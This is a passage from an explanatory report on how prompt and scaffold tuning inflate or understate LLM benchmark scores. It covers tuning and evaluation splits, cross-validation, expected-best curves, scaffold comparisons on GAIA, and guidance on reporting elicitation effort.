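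*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) reports close results on 150 clinical notes used for tuning and another 150 used for checking, though it measured agreement between prompts, not accuracy. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) reports that prompts chosen on small samples kept a median lead of 1.7 points over the other candidates on unseen items. Selecting a prompt on a small sample is therefore better than nothing, but the winning score should not be treated as a measurement of the prompt's performance.

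### Separating tuning from evaluation

The standard remedy is to keep the tuning and evaluation sets separate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its July 2026 best-practice document recommends three sets with no items in common:

- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand and reading the replies
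- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30% of the items, for the reported score only

An evaluator who tries twenty prompts on the evaluation set and reports the best score inflates the result as in the first example, but by more because there are fewer items.

On a small benchmark, this protection is expensive. If the 200 items in the example are split so that 50 are left for evaluation, the standard error at 60% accuracy is

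√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 6.9 points

which gives a 95% interval of nearly 14 points either way. This can even make the individual result less accurate. With a correlation of 0.7, the best of twenty prompts on all 200 items has a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 4.7 points, including the inflation. The score on 50 fresh items has no inflation, but its typical error is 6.9 points.

The split is still worth making if the score will be compared with others. Random errors go in both directions, and averaging over several benchmarks reduces them, but selection always raises the score, most of all for whoever tried the most settings. An evaluator with only 200 items, though, should probably try fewer settings or look for more items before giving up three quarters of the test.

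The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the Network notes that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. With 5,000 items, there is no need to tune on 3,500 of them. Tuning on 500 would leave 4,500 for evaluation, giving a standard error of 0.7 points.

Small tuning sets can also mislead an evaluator about which prompt to keep. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each scored 16 out of 24 on the tuning items but differed by 8.3 points on 120 unseen items. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), improvements of five to seven points on 20 medical consultations disappeared on 47 others. The latter paper recommends scoring the starting prompt on the evaluation set before the search begins and adopting the new prompt only if it does better on that set. The final comparison then takes only one more run.

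### Cross-validation

Cross-validation avoids setting aside a large part of a small benchmark. The evaluator divides the 200 items into five groups of 40, chooses the best prompt on four groups and scores it on the remaining one. The evaluator repeats this until each group has been held out once, then averages the five scores. Every item counts towards the result, but none is used to score a prompt that was chosen using it. In the worked example, the expected score is 60%, the correct value, and the standard error is back to about 3.5 points.

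If the list of prompts is fixed and the model has already answered every item with each one, this takes only arithmetic and no further runs. With a prompt optimiser, the whole search has to be repeated five times, because a prompt can't be tested fairly on items the optimiser used to write it. A prompt written by a person can't be tested fairly on items that person has read, either.

A different prompt may win each of the five rounds, so the average describes the procedure of tuning and then using the winner, not any one prompt. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that this is the right thing to measure. Their method starts with a finished shortlist of prompts and a separate pool of items. It repeatedly splits the pool into one part for choosing a prompt and another for scoring it, then averages the results.

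In their main experiments, however, they give every prompt on the shortlist some weight instead of picking the best. With their setting, two prompts that score 60% and 70% get weights of about 47.5% and 52.5%. The result is therefore close to the shortlist's average and probably understates what an evaluator would get by using only the best prompt.

### Tuning items count as data

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, showed early on how tuning can inflate a claim about a model. Researchers were reporting that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples, but many had used large sets of other labelled examples to choose their prompts and hyperparameters. Perez and colleagues tested how well the models did when the prompt also had to be chosen using only the handful of examples.

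"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested nine models, from a small version of GPT-2 to GPT-3, on completing factual statements, such as where a person was born. For each of 41 types of fact, it used five solved examples to choose among about 12 candidate prompts, either by cross-validation or by a related method that predicts each example from the ones before it. On average, the chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt as judged on held-out examples, and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. Using up to 40 examples didn't consistently help.

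Other hyperparameters were just as hard to choose. ADAPET, then the leading fine-tuning method in its field, averaged 77.2% on SuperGLUE with the best training settings, 73.9% with settings picked at random, and 73.0% with settings chosen by cross-validation on 32 examples.

Some of these differences may be due to selection bias. The "best" prompt was chosen for having the highest accuracy on the same examples used to report its score, so that score was probably a little too high. But this doesn't explain why cross-validation did no better than chance for ADAPET. With so few examples, the noise in each comparison can easily be larger than the difference between the settings.

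Perez and colleagues recommend treating every example used to make any decision as part of the method's data. The prompts may have been as good as the scores suggested, but the claim that a model needed only five examples was wrong. For the same reason, a score from a prompt tuned on 500 labelled questions doesn't show what a model can do for someone who has no labelled questions.

### Signs of overfitting

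METR advises evaluators to suspect overfitting if the score on the development set (its name for the tuning set) is much higher than the score on the test set, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two. With small sets, the failures may be more informative than the scores. If an agent scores around 60% on both 150 tuning items and 50 test items, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 8 points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. But if the agent handles a certain kind of obstacle on the tuning items and never on the test items, the prompt may contain a fix that works only on the tuning items.

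When an evaluator suspects overfitting, METR recommends also testing an agent that is less closely fitted to the tuning set. If an earlier version of the prompt does better on the evaluation set, the later changes may have hurt performance. METR also treats some results as warning signs, such as a much higher score on one task than on others of similar difficulty, or a success on a very hard task that might have been a lucky guess.

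A separate evaluation set won't catch every problem with an optimised prompt. *TextReg* (2026) points out that such a prompt may do well on unseen items from the same source but worse on harder versions or related tasks. For example, an evaluator who wants to make claims about programming in general should also test the optimised prompt on a second programming benchmark.

### When too little tuning is the larger error

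Tuning too little causes the opposite error, a large elicitation gap. The two errors partly cancel:

reported score − score with the best elicitation = inflation − elicitation gap

Here, the elicitation gap starts from the true accuracy of the chosen setting. An evaluator can estimate the inflation by scoring the same setting on fresh items. There is no such direct check for the gap, but the evaluator can see whether more tuning still helps:

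| Tuning-set score as tuning continues | Score on fresh items | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | There has been too little tuning so far |
| Rises | Stays level | The latest gains are mostly luck |
| Rises | Falls | The prompt is overfitting |

Checking prompts on fresh items after every change would turn those items into another tuning set, so it's better to check only a few times, at points fixed in advance. Hu and Tang tested this with 64 items not used in the search. Scoring the starting and current prompts on them removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Sixty-four items are enough to expose a large false gain, but detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred.

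Refusals, badly formatted answers and runs that end early in the transcripts also suggest too little tuning. METR lists other signs, including low success on relatively easy tasks and basic skills, such as following instructions, that seem worse than in the previous generation of models. It also warns that evaluators may be gaming the test to make the model look weaker if the total score drops after they exclude or rerun failed attempts.

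At the start of a search, too little tuning usually distorts a score more than selection does. A prompt that causes the marking program to miss nearly every correct answer can lower the score by tens of points, far more than a typical selection effect on a few hundred items. Once the prompt is competent, selection tends to matter more. With Qwen3.5-4B, Hu and Tang found that the first round of rewriting produced nearly all of the final gain over a one-sentence prompt. When they started from a good prompt and tuned it on 16 items, scores on those items rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on unseen items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

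Accepting a new prompt only if it beats the old one by a statistically significant margin can produce worse prompts. When Hu and Tang tried this on TREC, the final prompts scored 7.4 points lower on unseen items for the smaller model and 12.3 points lower for the larger one than when they kept any prompt that scored higher. With few tuning items, most real improvements are too small to be significant, so the strict rule rejects them along with the false ones. An evaluator can follow weak evidence during the search as long as the reported score comes from items not used in the search.

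## Fixed, average or best settings: what each score measures

An evaluator who compares several models can run them all with one protocol, average each model's scores over many reasonable prompts, or look for the best protocol for each model. These methods measure different things:

| Method | What the score measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed protocol | Performance under exactly these conditions | The conditions may happen to suit one model |
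| Average over prompts | Typical performance for someone who hasn't tuned the prompt | The list may include prompts that nobody would use |
| Best protocol found for each | An estimate of the most each model can do | One model may get more effort or more luck |

Suppose two models have these true accuracies, in per cent, with five equally sensible prompts:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Average | Maximum |
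|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 70 | 74 | 71 | 73 | 72 | 74 |
| B | 60 | 84 | 58 | 66 | 62 | 66 | 84 |

Model A leads by 6 points on the average score, and model B leads by 10 points on the maximum. With a fixed protocol, A wins under four of the prompts and B wins only under prompt 2. A company whose customers write their own prompts should probably choose A. A company that will write one prompt and reuse it many times should choose B, as long as it can find prompt 2. In a real test, B's lead would also be partly luck, because the best of several measured scores tends to be too high.

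### Fixed settings in practice

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, mostly uses fixed settings. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 5.0 of its index combines nine evaluations and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Every model gets the same number of runs per task, from one to five depending on the evaluation. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on version 4.0, adds that all models receive identical prompts and that their only tools are a command line and the web. However, the temperature can vary by model. In mid-2026 it was 0 or 0.6 unless the developer recommended another value.

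An evaluation with fixed settings takes few resources, is easy for others to repeat, and gives no model extra tuning. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, usually good enough for comparing models on agent tasks, but it recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out how much the best systems can do.

### Average and maximum over many prompts

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, proposed different scores for different uses. If *a*ᵢ is a model's accuracy on a task with prompt template *i*, and there are *n* templates, then

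average performance = (1/*n*) Σ *a*ᵢ

maximum performance = max *a*ᵢ

They recommend that developers report the average score when they present a new model, because it shows how well the model performs across different wordings. The maximum is for people building one application that will put every input into the same template. They should check the highest-scoring template on new samples.

For a platform with many uses, Mizrahi and colleagues combine the two scores:

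saturation = 1 − (maximum − average)

combined score = saturation × maximum

In the example, A gets 0.98 × 0.74 = 0.73 and B gets 0.82 × 0.84 = 0.69, so A scores higher. But the combined score can fall when an evaluator finds a better template. Suppose a model averages 50% over 200 templates and its best template scores 75%, for a combined score of 0.56. If the evaluator then finds a template that scores 95%, the average barely changes and the combined score falls to about 0.52. It's safer to report the average and the maximum separately.

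Mizrahi and colleagues tested 16 open models with up to 15 billion parameters, and ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models. They used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the instructions for simple word tasks (LMentry) and harder reasoning tasks (BIG-bench Hard). After people checked the paraphrases, about 240 usable templates per task remained for LMentry and 175 for BIG-bench Hard. On one reasoning task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 with one template and ninth with another. Those two templates produced the most different rankings, but on the vast majority of tasks, the top three models under the benchmark's own instruction weren't the top three by average or maximum score across templates.

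In a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for the highest score with their best templates, at 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% across all templates. The marking may explain part of these gaps. The study marked replies with automatic scripts, and Hua and colleagues later found that a more flexible judge removed much of the apparent sensitivity on some benchmarks. An average over 240 templates may therefore partly measure how often a small model's replies had the expected format.

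Estimating the average can take no more computation than a normal run through the benchmark. For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues drew a new template at random for each item, and they repeated the run 20 times for a more precise result. The benchmark's own instruction is a poor substitute for this average. It scored higher in 72.5% of cases, and by 21 points on average for davinci, the oldest model. One possible reason is that models saw well-known instructions in training. Mizrahi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sun and colleagues in which models did better on instructions they had been trained on. A fixed prompt from a famous benchmark can therefore overstate how well a model does in typical use.

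### Estimating the whole distribution from a few runs

To find the maximum, or the spread of scores, an evaluator needs a score for every template. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so 100 templates would take 1.4 million runs per model. PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates all the scores from a small fraction of these runs. It uses a model from educational testing, where examiners have long had to separate the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question. In its simplest form,

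*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ)))

where *θ*ᵢ describes how well template *i* works and *β*ⱼ how hard question *j* is. With a *θ* of 1, the model has a 73% chance on a question with a *β* of 0 and a 27% chance on one with a *β* of 2. The procedure is:

1. Pick a small sample of template–question pairs, spread evenly over the templates and the questions.
2. Run the model on these pairs and mark the answers.
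3. Find the values of *θ* and *β* that best fit the results, which takes a few seconds on a laptop.
4. Use these values to predict the chance of success for every pair that wasn't run.
5. Estimate each template's score from its real and predicted results, and sort the estimates to get the distribution.

The estimate in the last step is

score of template *i* ≈ (correct answers observed + sum of predicted chances) / number of questions

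With 200 runs and 100 templates, each template gets only two questions, so averaging its observed answers can only give 0%, 50% or 100%, and a template that happens to get two hard questions will score misleadingly low. PromptEval adjusts for the difficulty of the questions. Its more advanced versions also use the templates' wording or punctuation, so results from similar templates can inform the estimate for a template with very few runs.

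With 200 runs per task, PromptEval accurately estimated the median score on MMLU, BIG-bench Hard and LMentry. That was about 1% of all possible runs on the first two benchmarks. Maia Polo and colleagues estimated that an accurate distribution of scores takes as many runs as two to four ordinary evaluations with a single prompt. The highest and lowest scores were harder to estimate, so PromptEval is more useful for measuring typical performance than for finding the maximum.

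Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median score across templates as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what a user unfamiliar with prompting might get. The expert figure is probably too low for many tasks, because an expert reads the replies and rewrites the prompt, and may find a better one than any of the 100 templates. There is also little reason to think that novices write like the worst 5% of a set of machine-generated templates. How to choose the templates is still an open question, as Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge.

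The choice between an average and a maximum matters less on some tests. Among 15 open models run on MMLU with 100 templates, Llama 3 70B Instruct had the highest overall score with every template. In individual subjects, though, most models had an average gap of around 10 points between their best and worst templates.

### Whether to tune each model separately

The case for choosing settings separately for each model is that a prompt that suits one model can understate another's ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science argues that a result from an unsuitable prompt is weak evidence of what the model could do with a suitable one. Medprompt, a prompting method that Microsoft developed for medical questions, relies partly on few-shot examples. *From Medprompt to o1* reports that few-shot examples made o1 perform worse, while o1-preview with no special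 prompting largely outperformed GPT-4 models with Medprompt. An evaluator who gave o1 and a GPT-4 model the same examples to be fair would have understated o1's ability. In Aali and colleagues' study, most of the rankings changed when each model had its best prompt.

The argument against tuning each model separately is that the evaluator can decide which model wins, even by accident. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time horizon study, and less on the others. Uneven tuning is reasonable if each result is a lower bound on what that model can do, but it makes comparisons between models harder to interpret. Epoch AI also warns that an evaluator who customises the scaffold for each model may fit it to the test.

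Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 in 2023 shows how much the prompting method can matter. Its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), has these MMLU results:

| Prompting method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of thought, with a fallback | 90.04% | 87.29% |

With the second method, the model answers each question 32 times with a chain of thought. If enough answers agree, the one they agree on counts. Otherwise, the model's most likely answer without a chain of thought counts. Google chose the required level of agreement using separate validation data. The method raised Gemini Ultra's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by 0.9.

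Within each row, both models use the same method, but GPT-4 scores higher in one row and Gemini Ultra in the other. Google led with Gemini Ultra's highest score, 90.04%. In the text, it compared this with the previous record of 86.4%, which GPT-4 had set with five examples, so part of the gap came from the method. It also called Gemini Ultra the first model to beat human experts, who scored 89.8%, though with five examples the model's score would have been about six points short of theirs.

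Microsoft then spent a couple of days tuning GPT-4. *Steering at the Frontier* reports scores of 89.1% with Medprompt and five calls to the model per question, 89.56% with 20 calls, and 90.10% with a version that also used simpler prompts. The final lead over Gemini Ultra was 0.06 points, or about eight questions out of 14,000, while each score has a standard error of about 0.25 points. The result shows that a few days of prompting could erase a lead of nearly three points, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 was the better model. Most other evaluators couldn't have done the same tuning at the time, because the last step used confidence scores that the public interface didn't yet provide. The post doesn't report any similar tuning of Gemini Ultra.

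### Equal tuning budgets

A natural compromise is to give every model the same amount of tuning. In the example with models A and B, suppose the evaluator tries some of the five prompts at random and keeps the best one for each model. On average, the true accuracies of the chosen prompts would be:

| Prompts tried | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 73.0 | 71.8 |
| 3 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
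| 4 | 73.8 | 80.4 |
| 5 | 74.0 | 84.0 |

With equal budgets, A wins if the evaluator tries one or two prompts, and B wins with three or more. Unequal budgets can also change the winner. If the evaluator tries five prompts for A and only two for B, A wins by 74.0 to 71.8. Equal budgets solve this problem, but the winner still depends on the size of the budget the evaluator chooses.

It's also unclear which measure of effort should be equal across models. Testing the same number of prompts costs more with an expensive model, so equal spending gives that model fewer tries. Equal hours of work favour the model that the evaluator knows best. If the search starts from a prompt written for model A, much of the search for model B may go on undoing choices that suited A. Starting from each developer's recommended prompt and settings would reduce this problem, though some developers give better advice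 than others.

Even so, equal budgets are much better than unmeasured effort, because the result shows which model does better for someone who can do that much tuning. The choice of budget doesn't matter if one model leads at every budget, but if the lead changes, as it does here, the evaluator should report at which budget. Train-before-test applies the same idea to fine-tuning by giving every model the same training data.

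### Scores that depend on the scaffold

For agents, the choice of scaffold raises the same problem. In June 2026, Starace published a comparison of three scaffolds on five models, with hypotheses registered in advance. The test was GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace ran every combination of model and scaffold three times on each of 139 questions, 53 from the easiest level and 86 from the next. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. All models ran with reasoning switched off.

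The scaffolds were:

- ReAct, in which one agent alternates between planning and acting
- planner–actor–rater, in which the model plans, carries out the plan and judges the answer in three separate roles
- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without using tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt

On the harder questions, accuracy in per cent was as follows, leaving out runs that ended because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models:

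| Model | ReAct | Planner–actor–rater | Planner-then-executor | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 35.5 | 50.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 65.9 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 74.0 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 76.9 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 78.8 | 82.2 |

The pattern in the made-up example also occurs with real models. GPT-5.5 has the highest average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 both have a higher maximum. The maxima are close, and their 95% intervals overlap, so this isn't strong evidence about which of the three is best.

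Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family, this held on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. The gap between the best and worst scaffold on the easier questions was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Starace concludes that a score from one scaffold is an estimate conditional on that scaffold, and that the elicitation gap won't necessarily shrink as models improve.

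The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain. The fault ended 43 of Opus's 258 runs with the planner–actor–rater scaffold on the harder questions and none of its ReAct runs. Opus's gap between these two scaffolds would be 14 points if all 43 runs had gone on to fail and 31 points if all had gone on to succeed.

The bigger problem is that ReAct had a web browser instead of the other scaffolds' search tool, and had no text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and the gap between them on the harder questions shrank as the Claude models got stronger, from 26.2 points for Haiku to 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus. Opus's 28-point gap may therefore come largely from the tools. Tools are part of elicitation too, so an evaluator who ran Opus only in ReAct would still have badly understated its ability. But the result is only weak evidence that strong models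 are sensitive to how a scaffold organises their work.

Rankings may also be more stable than scores. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga, covering 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but the agents' ranking stayed stable. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, which takes little extra work, to check whether a score depends heavily on the first.

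### Matching the effort to the user of concern

In a risk assessment, the right amount of elicitation depends on who might misuse the model. The AI Security Institute proposes using elicitation experiments to judge what a model can do for different kinds of malicious actor. These actors differ in their technical skill at elicitation, in whether they know enough about the subject to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in how much computing power they can afford. In symbols, the relevant score for a user *u* is

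score(*u*) = max over *p* in *P*(*u*) of accuracy(*p*)

where *P*(*u*) is the set of protocols that the user could realistically find, recognise as good and pay for. For a novice, this may be a few simple prompts in an ordinary chat window. For a well-funded group with its own engineers, it may include custom scaffolds, large token budgets and, if the weights are available, fine-tuning. A maximum over everything the evaluator tried therefore stands for a well-resourced user. If the evaluator reports it as what anyone could do, the risk from novices will look too high. If the evaluator tests only simple prompts, the risk from experts will look too low.

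The best prompt's score is relevant to a user only if they can recognise which prompt is good. An evaluator can pick the best of a hundred prompts because the test has an answer key. Someone attempting a dangerous task may be unable to tell which prompt gave correct instructions, unless they are an expert or can safely test the result.

Many unskilled users can collectively do better than any one of them. If ten people each try one of model B's five prompts at random, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them uses the prompt that scores 84%. When a single success is enough to cause harm, the maximum may be more relevant than the average, even if every user is a novice. Novices can also copy prompts and scaffolds that experts have published, so an evaluator estimating what novices can do should include those that are already public.

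## How to report the effort spent on elicitation

Readers need to know how much work went into a score to tell whether it reflects what a novice or a well-funded expert could get from the model. The final prompt, temperature and token budget let somebody else rerun the test, but they look the same whether the evaluator wrote the prompt in ten minutes or picked it from two hundred candidates over a month. Only a record of the search shows how hard the result was to get and whether a little more work would probably have raised it.

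### What to record about the search

*The Prompt Report* is unusual in giving the hours, steps and labelled posts that went into its entrapment prompt. An evaluator can record five things about a search:

| What to record | What readers learn from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Settings tried and discarded, with their scores | How much of the best score may be luck | Near-copies count as much as new ideas |
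| Person-hours | How much work it would take to match the result | An expert gets more done in an hour than a beginner |
| Compute used in the search | Who could afford the same search | Prices change quickly |
| Labelled data used for tuning | Whether someone without labelled data could do the same | It's easy to forget items that somebody only read |
| Best score at several points in the search | Whether more tuning was likely to help | A search can stall because the method is weak |

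The number of settings matters because the best of many scores is partly luck. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured this effect in automated machine learning, where a program searches for a model and its settings. On 58 classification datasets, it compared the best test score among the candidates with the test score of the candidate that did best on separate validation data. The average difference was 0.11 points with two candidates, 0.13 with ten and 0.27 with 80, although only a minority of the searches reached 80. A formula based on the number of candidates and the noise in their scores gave an upper limit of 1.30 points, about five times the measured difference. The number of tries alone therefore gives readers only a rough idea of the inflation, but they could estimate it properly from the item-by-item results for each setting.

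Evaluators should report hours and compute together. An evaluator who hands the search to an AI agent may spend ten minutes of their own time and hundreds of dollars on tokens, which would look like almost no effort if only the hours were reported. An evaluator who starts from the developer's recommended prompt also benefits from someone else's earlier work. Nobody can measure that work exactly, but the evaluator can at least report where the starting prompt came from.

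To show whether scores were still rising, the evaluator can report the best tuning-set score after the first setting, halfway through the search and at the end. On 200 items, a gain of half a percentage point in the second half of the search amounts to one item. A level score doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, because a stronger optimiser might find a better setting.

### The expected-best curve

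Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed publishing the whole search as a curve. For each number of tries *n*, the curve gives the score that the best of *n* randomly chosen settings would reach on average. The best of *n* tries is at most *v* only if every one of them is at most *v*, and the probability of that is *P*(score ≤ *v*)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that every try falls below *v* leaves the probability that the best is exactly *v*. The curve is therefore

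expected best after *n* tries = Σ *v* × (*P*(score ≤ *v*)ⁿ − *P*(score < *v*)ⁿ)

where the sum runs over the possible scores. The evaluator estimates the probabilities from the scores that the search has already produced, so the curve needs no extra runs.

Suppose a setting is equally likely to score 50, 55, 60, 65 or 70. After one try, the expected best is just the average, 60. After three tries, the chance that at least one of them scored 70 is 1 − (4/5)³, or 0.488. The other probabilities follow in the same way:

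| Best of three tries | Probability | Score × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.008 | 0.40 |
| 55 | 0.056 | 3.08 |
| 60 | 0.152 | 9.12 |
| 65 | 0.296 | 19.24 |
| 70 | 0.488 | 34.16 |

The last column sums to 66, so two extra tries add six points on average. The next two add only about two more.

The formula allows the same score to be drawn more than once. This is correct if the five scores are all the possible outcomes, but an evaluator usually has five results from a much larger pool of settings. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that the formula then gives values that are too low on average, and derived an unbiased alternative. It counts only sets in which no result is repeated, as does the unbiased estimator of pass@k. Three of the five results can be chosen in ten ways. The best score is 70 in six of these sets, 65 in three and 60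 in one, so the average is 67.5.

| Tries | Original formula | Unbiased formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 66.0 | 67.5 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 69.0 |
| 5 | 67.9 | 70.0 |

The unbiased formula isn't necessarily the better one. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) simulated searches of 15 to 30 tries for two models and found that the unbiased formula favoured the worse model more often than the original formula did. They made the comparison at the full number of tries, where the unbiased formula returns the best score found, which varies a lot from one search to the next. They recommend the original formula. With 100 tries, the two curves were nearly the same. For a search of five or ten prompts, the choice of formula can change the estimate by a point or two, so the report should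 name the formula used.

### Comparing results with unequal effort

Suppose one evaluator tries five prompts on model A and gets the five scores above. Another tries three prompts on model B and gets a best score of 68. Model A's best score is higher, at 70. But A's expected best score after three prompts is only 66 or 67.5, depending on the formula, so the two extra prompts could account for its whole lead.

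If B had been ahead, the unequal effort wouldn't have mattered, since more tries could only have raised B's best score. As a general rule, Dodge and colleagues consider a lead convincing if the winner had the smaller budget. If the winner had the larger one, the lead might come from the model, the budget or both.

In one experiment, researchers tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a small neural network, on the task of sorting film reviews into five grades. Logistic regression had the higher expected best score for up to about ten settings, and the neural network had the higher one after that. The final scores, 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the neural network, don't show that logistic regression was the better choice for anyone with time to try only five settings.

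The curve can also suggest how much tuning went into an older result. Dodge and colleagues examined four models with published scores on SciTail, a test of whether one statement follows from another. They estimated that it would take two random settings to match the simplest model's score and 20 to match the newly proposed model's. The original paper didn't describe its search, so these estimates depend on the range of settings that Dodge and colleagues chose, but they still suggest that the new model was tuned more than its rivals.

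The formula's main limitation for elicitation is that it assumes random, independent tries. This assumption fits a search over randomly drawn layouts, sets of few-shot examples or learning rates, but not a person who writes each prompt after reading what went wrong with the last one. The engineer in *The Prompt Report* couldn't have written his last prompt first, so a curve that shuffles the order would make good prompts look too easy to find. For searches by hand, and for optimisers such as GEPA that learn from earlier failures, it's better to plot the best score so far in the order the tries were made. Repeating the search, as Lumer and colleagues did with GEPA, shows how much the outcome depends on luck.

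Both kinds of curve normally use tuning-set scores, which are somewhat inflated, so the headline score still has to come from the evaluation set. An equal number of tries may not be equal effort if the evaluator knows one model much better.

### What current guidance covers

Four documents are especially relevant to evaluators who want to know what to report:

| Guidance | Status | Settings | Effort |
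|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Documentation of the protocol settings | Tracking of results |
| The International Network's best-practice document | Voluntary | Documentation of settings, provider and safeguards | A record of what evaluators tried, what they discarded and why |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Commitment for companies that sign | Reproducible evaluations | A minimum standard of elicitation |
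| METR's elicitation guidelines | Voluntary | A written account of each failure | A declaration that the evaluators know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically |

NIST released its draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It does not appear to have published a final version, and the International Network still cited the January draft in July. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators document their settings, consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and qualify their claims. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers also wanted evaluators to report how much results vary between runs and when the prompt changes.

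The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for the most detail about the search for prompts and settings. It asks evaluators to record each change they made, why they made it, and how the results responded. It also recommends labelling every log as a debugging, development or final run, which would make it easy to count the settings tried. But its document is mainly about keeping records, and an evaluator could follow it without publishing them. The Network doesn't ask evaluators to report the hours they spent or whether scores were still rising when the search ended.

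The EU Code comes closest to being binding. Signing is voluntary, but signatories commit to its measures and can use them to show that they comply with the legally binding EU AI Act. Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the Network notes. It also requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and at least match what the relevant malicious users could do. The appendix does not specify how an outsider would check whether a signatory's elicitation effort met this standard.

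METR's guidelines address the elicitation gap more directly by having evaluators declare, at the end of an evaluation, that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR means by this that the evaluators don't expect another team to do significantly better on the evaluation set. They don't have to rule out that a team trying a hundred strategies would find a large improvement within a week. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat the score. METR could hardly have made this declaration about its o1-preview result, because it considered that result too low.

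Evaluators who have barely tried can truthfully declare that they know of no easy improvement. The declaration is much more informative alongside a record of the search, because readers can then judge whether the evaluators searched enough to have found one.

### What evaluators disclose in practice

The clearest figures on how papers report their searches for the best settings are old. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 14% described the search method, 10% gave the number of settings tried, and 8% gave the range searched.

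Audits from 2026 measure whether papers disclose their settings more than whether they disclose the search behind them. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe finding two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which to cite. They then scored 12 well-known benchmark papers, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of five fields: benchmark identity, scaffold and environment, inference settings, cost, and failure breakdown.

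The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers reported tokens, time or money for its test runs. Removing the field for scaffolds, which applies only to agents, would lower the agent average slightly, to 0.36. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's table therefore doesn't support their suggestion that this field pulls the average down.

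One auditor scored all the papers in a single pass, scoring two of the agent papers from an abstract and a code repository because the full text wouldn't load. A second auditor might move a few scores by half a step, but three such changes would shift the agent average by less than 0.04. The choice of papers is a bigger limitation. All 12 introduced benchmarks, and later reports that use those benchmarks may disclose more or less. The five fields also don't cover how many settings the researchers tried, so a paper could score a perfect 1 even if they tested a hundred prompts and reported only the best one.

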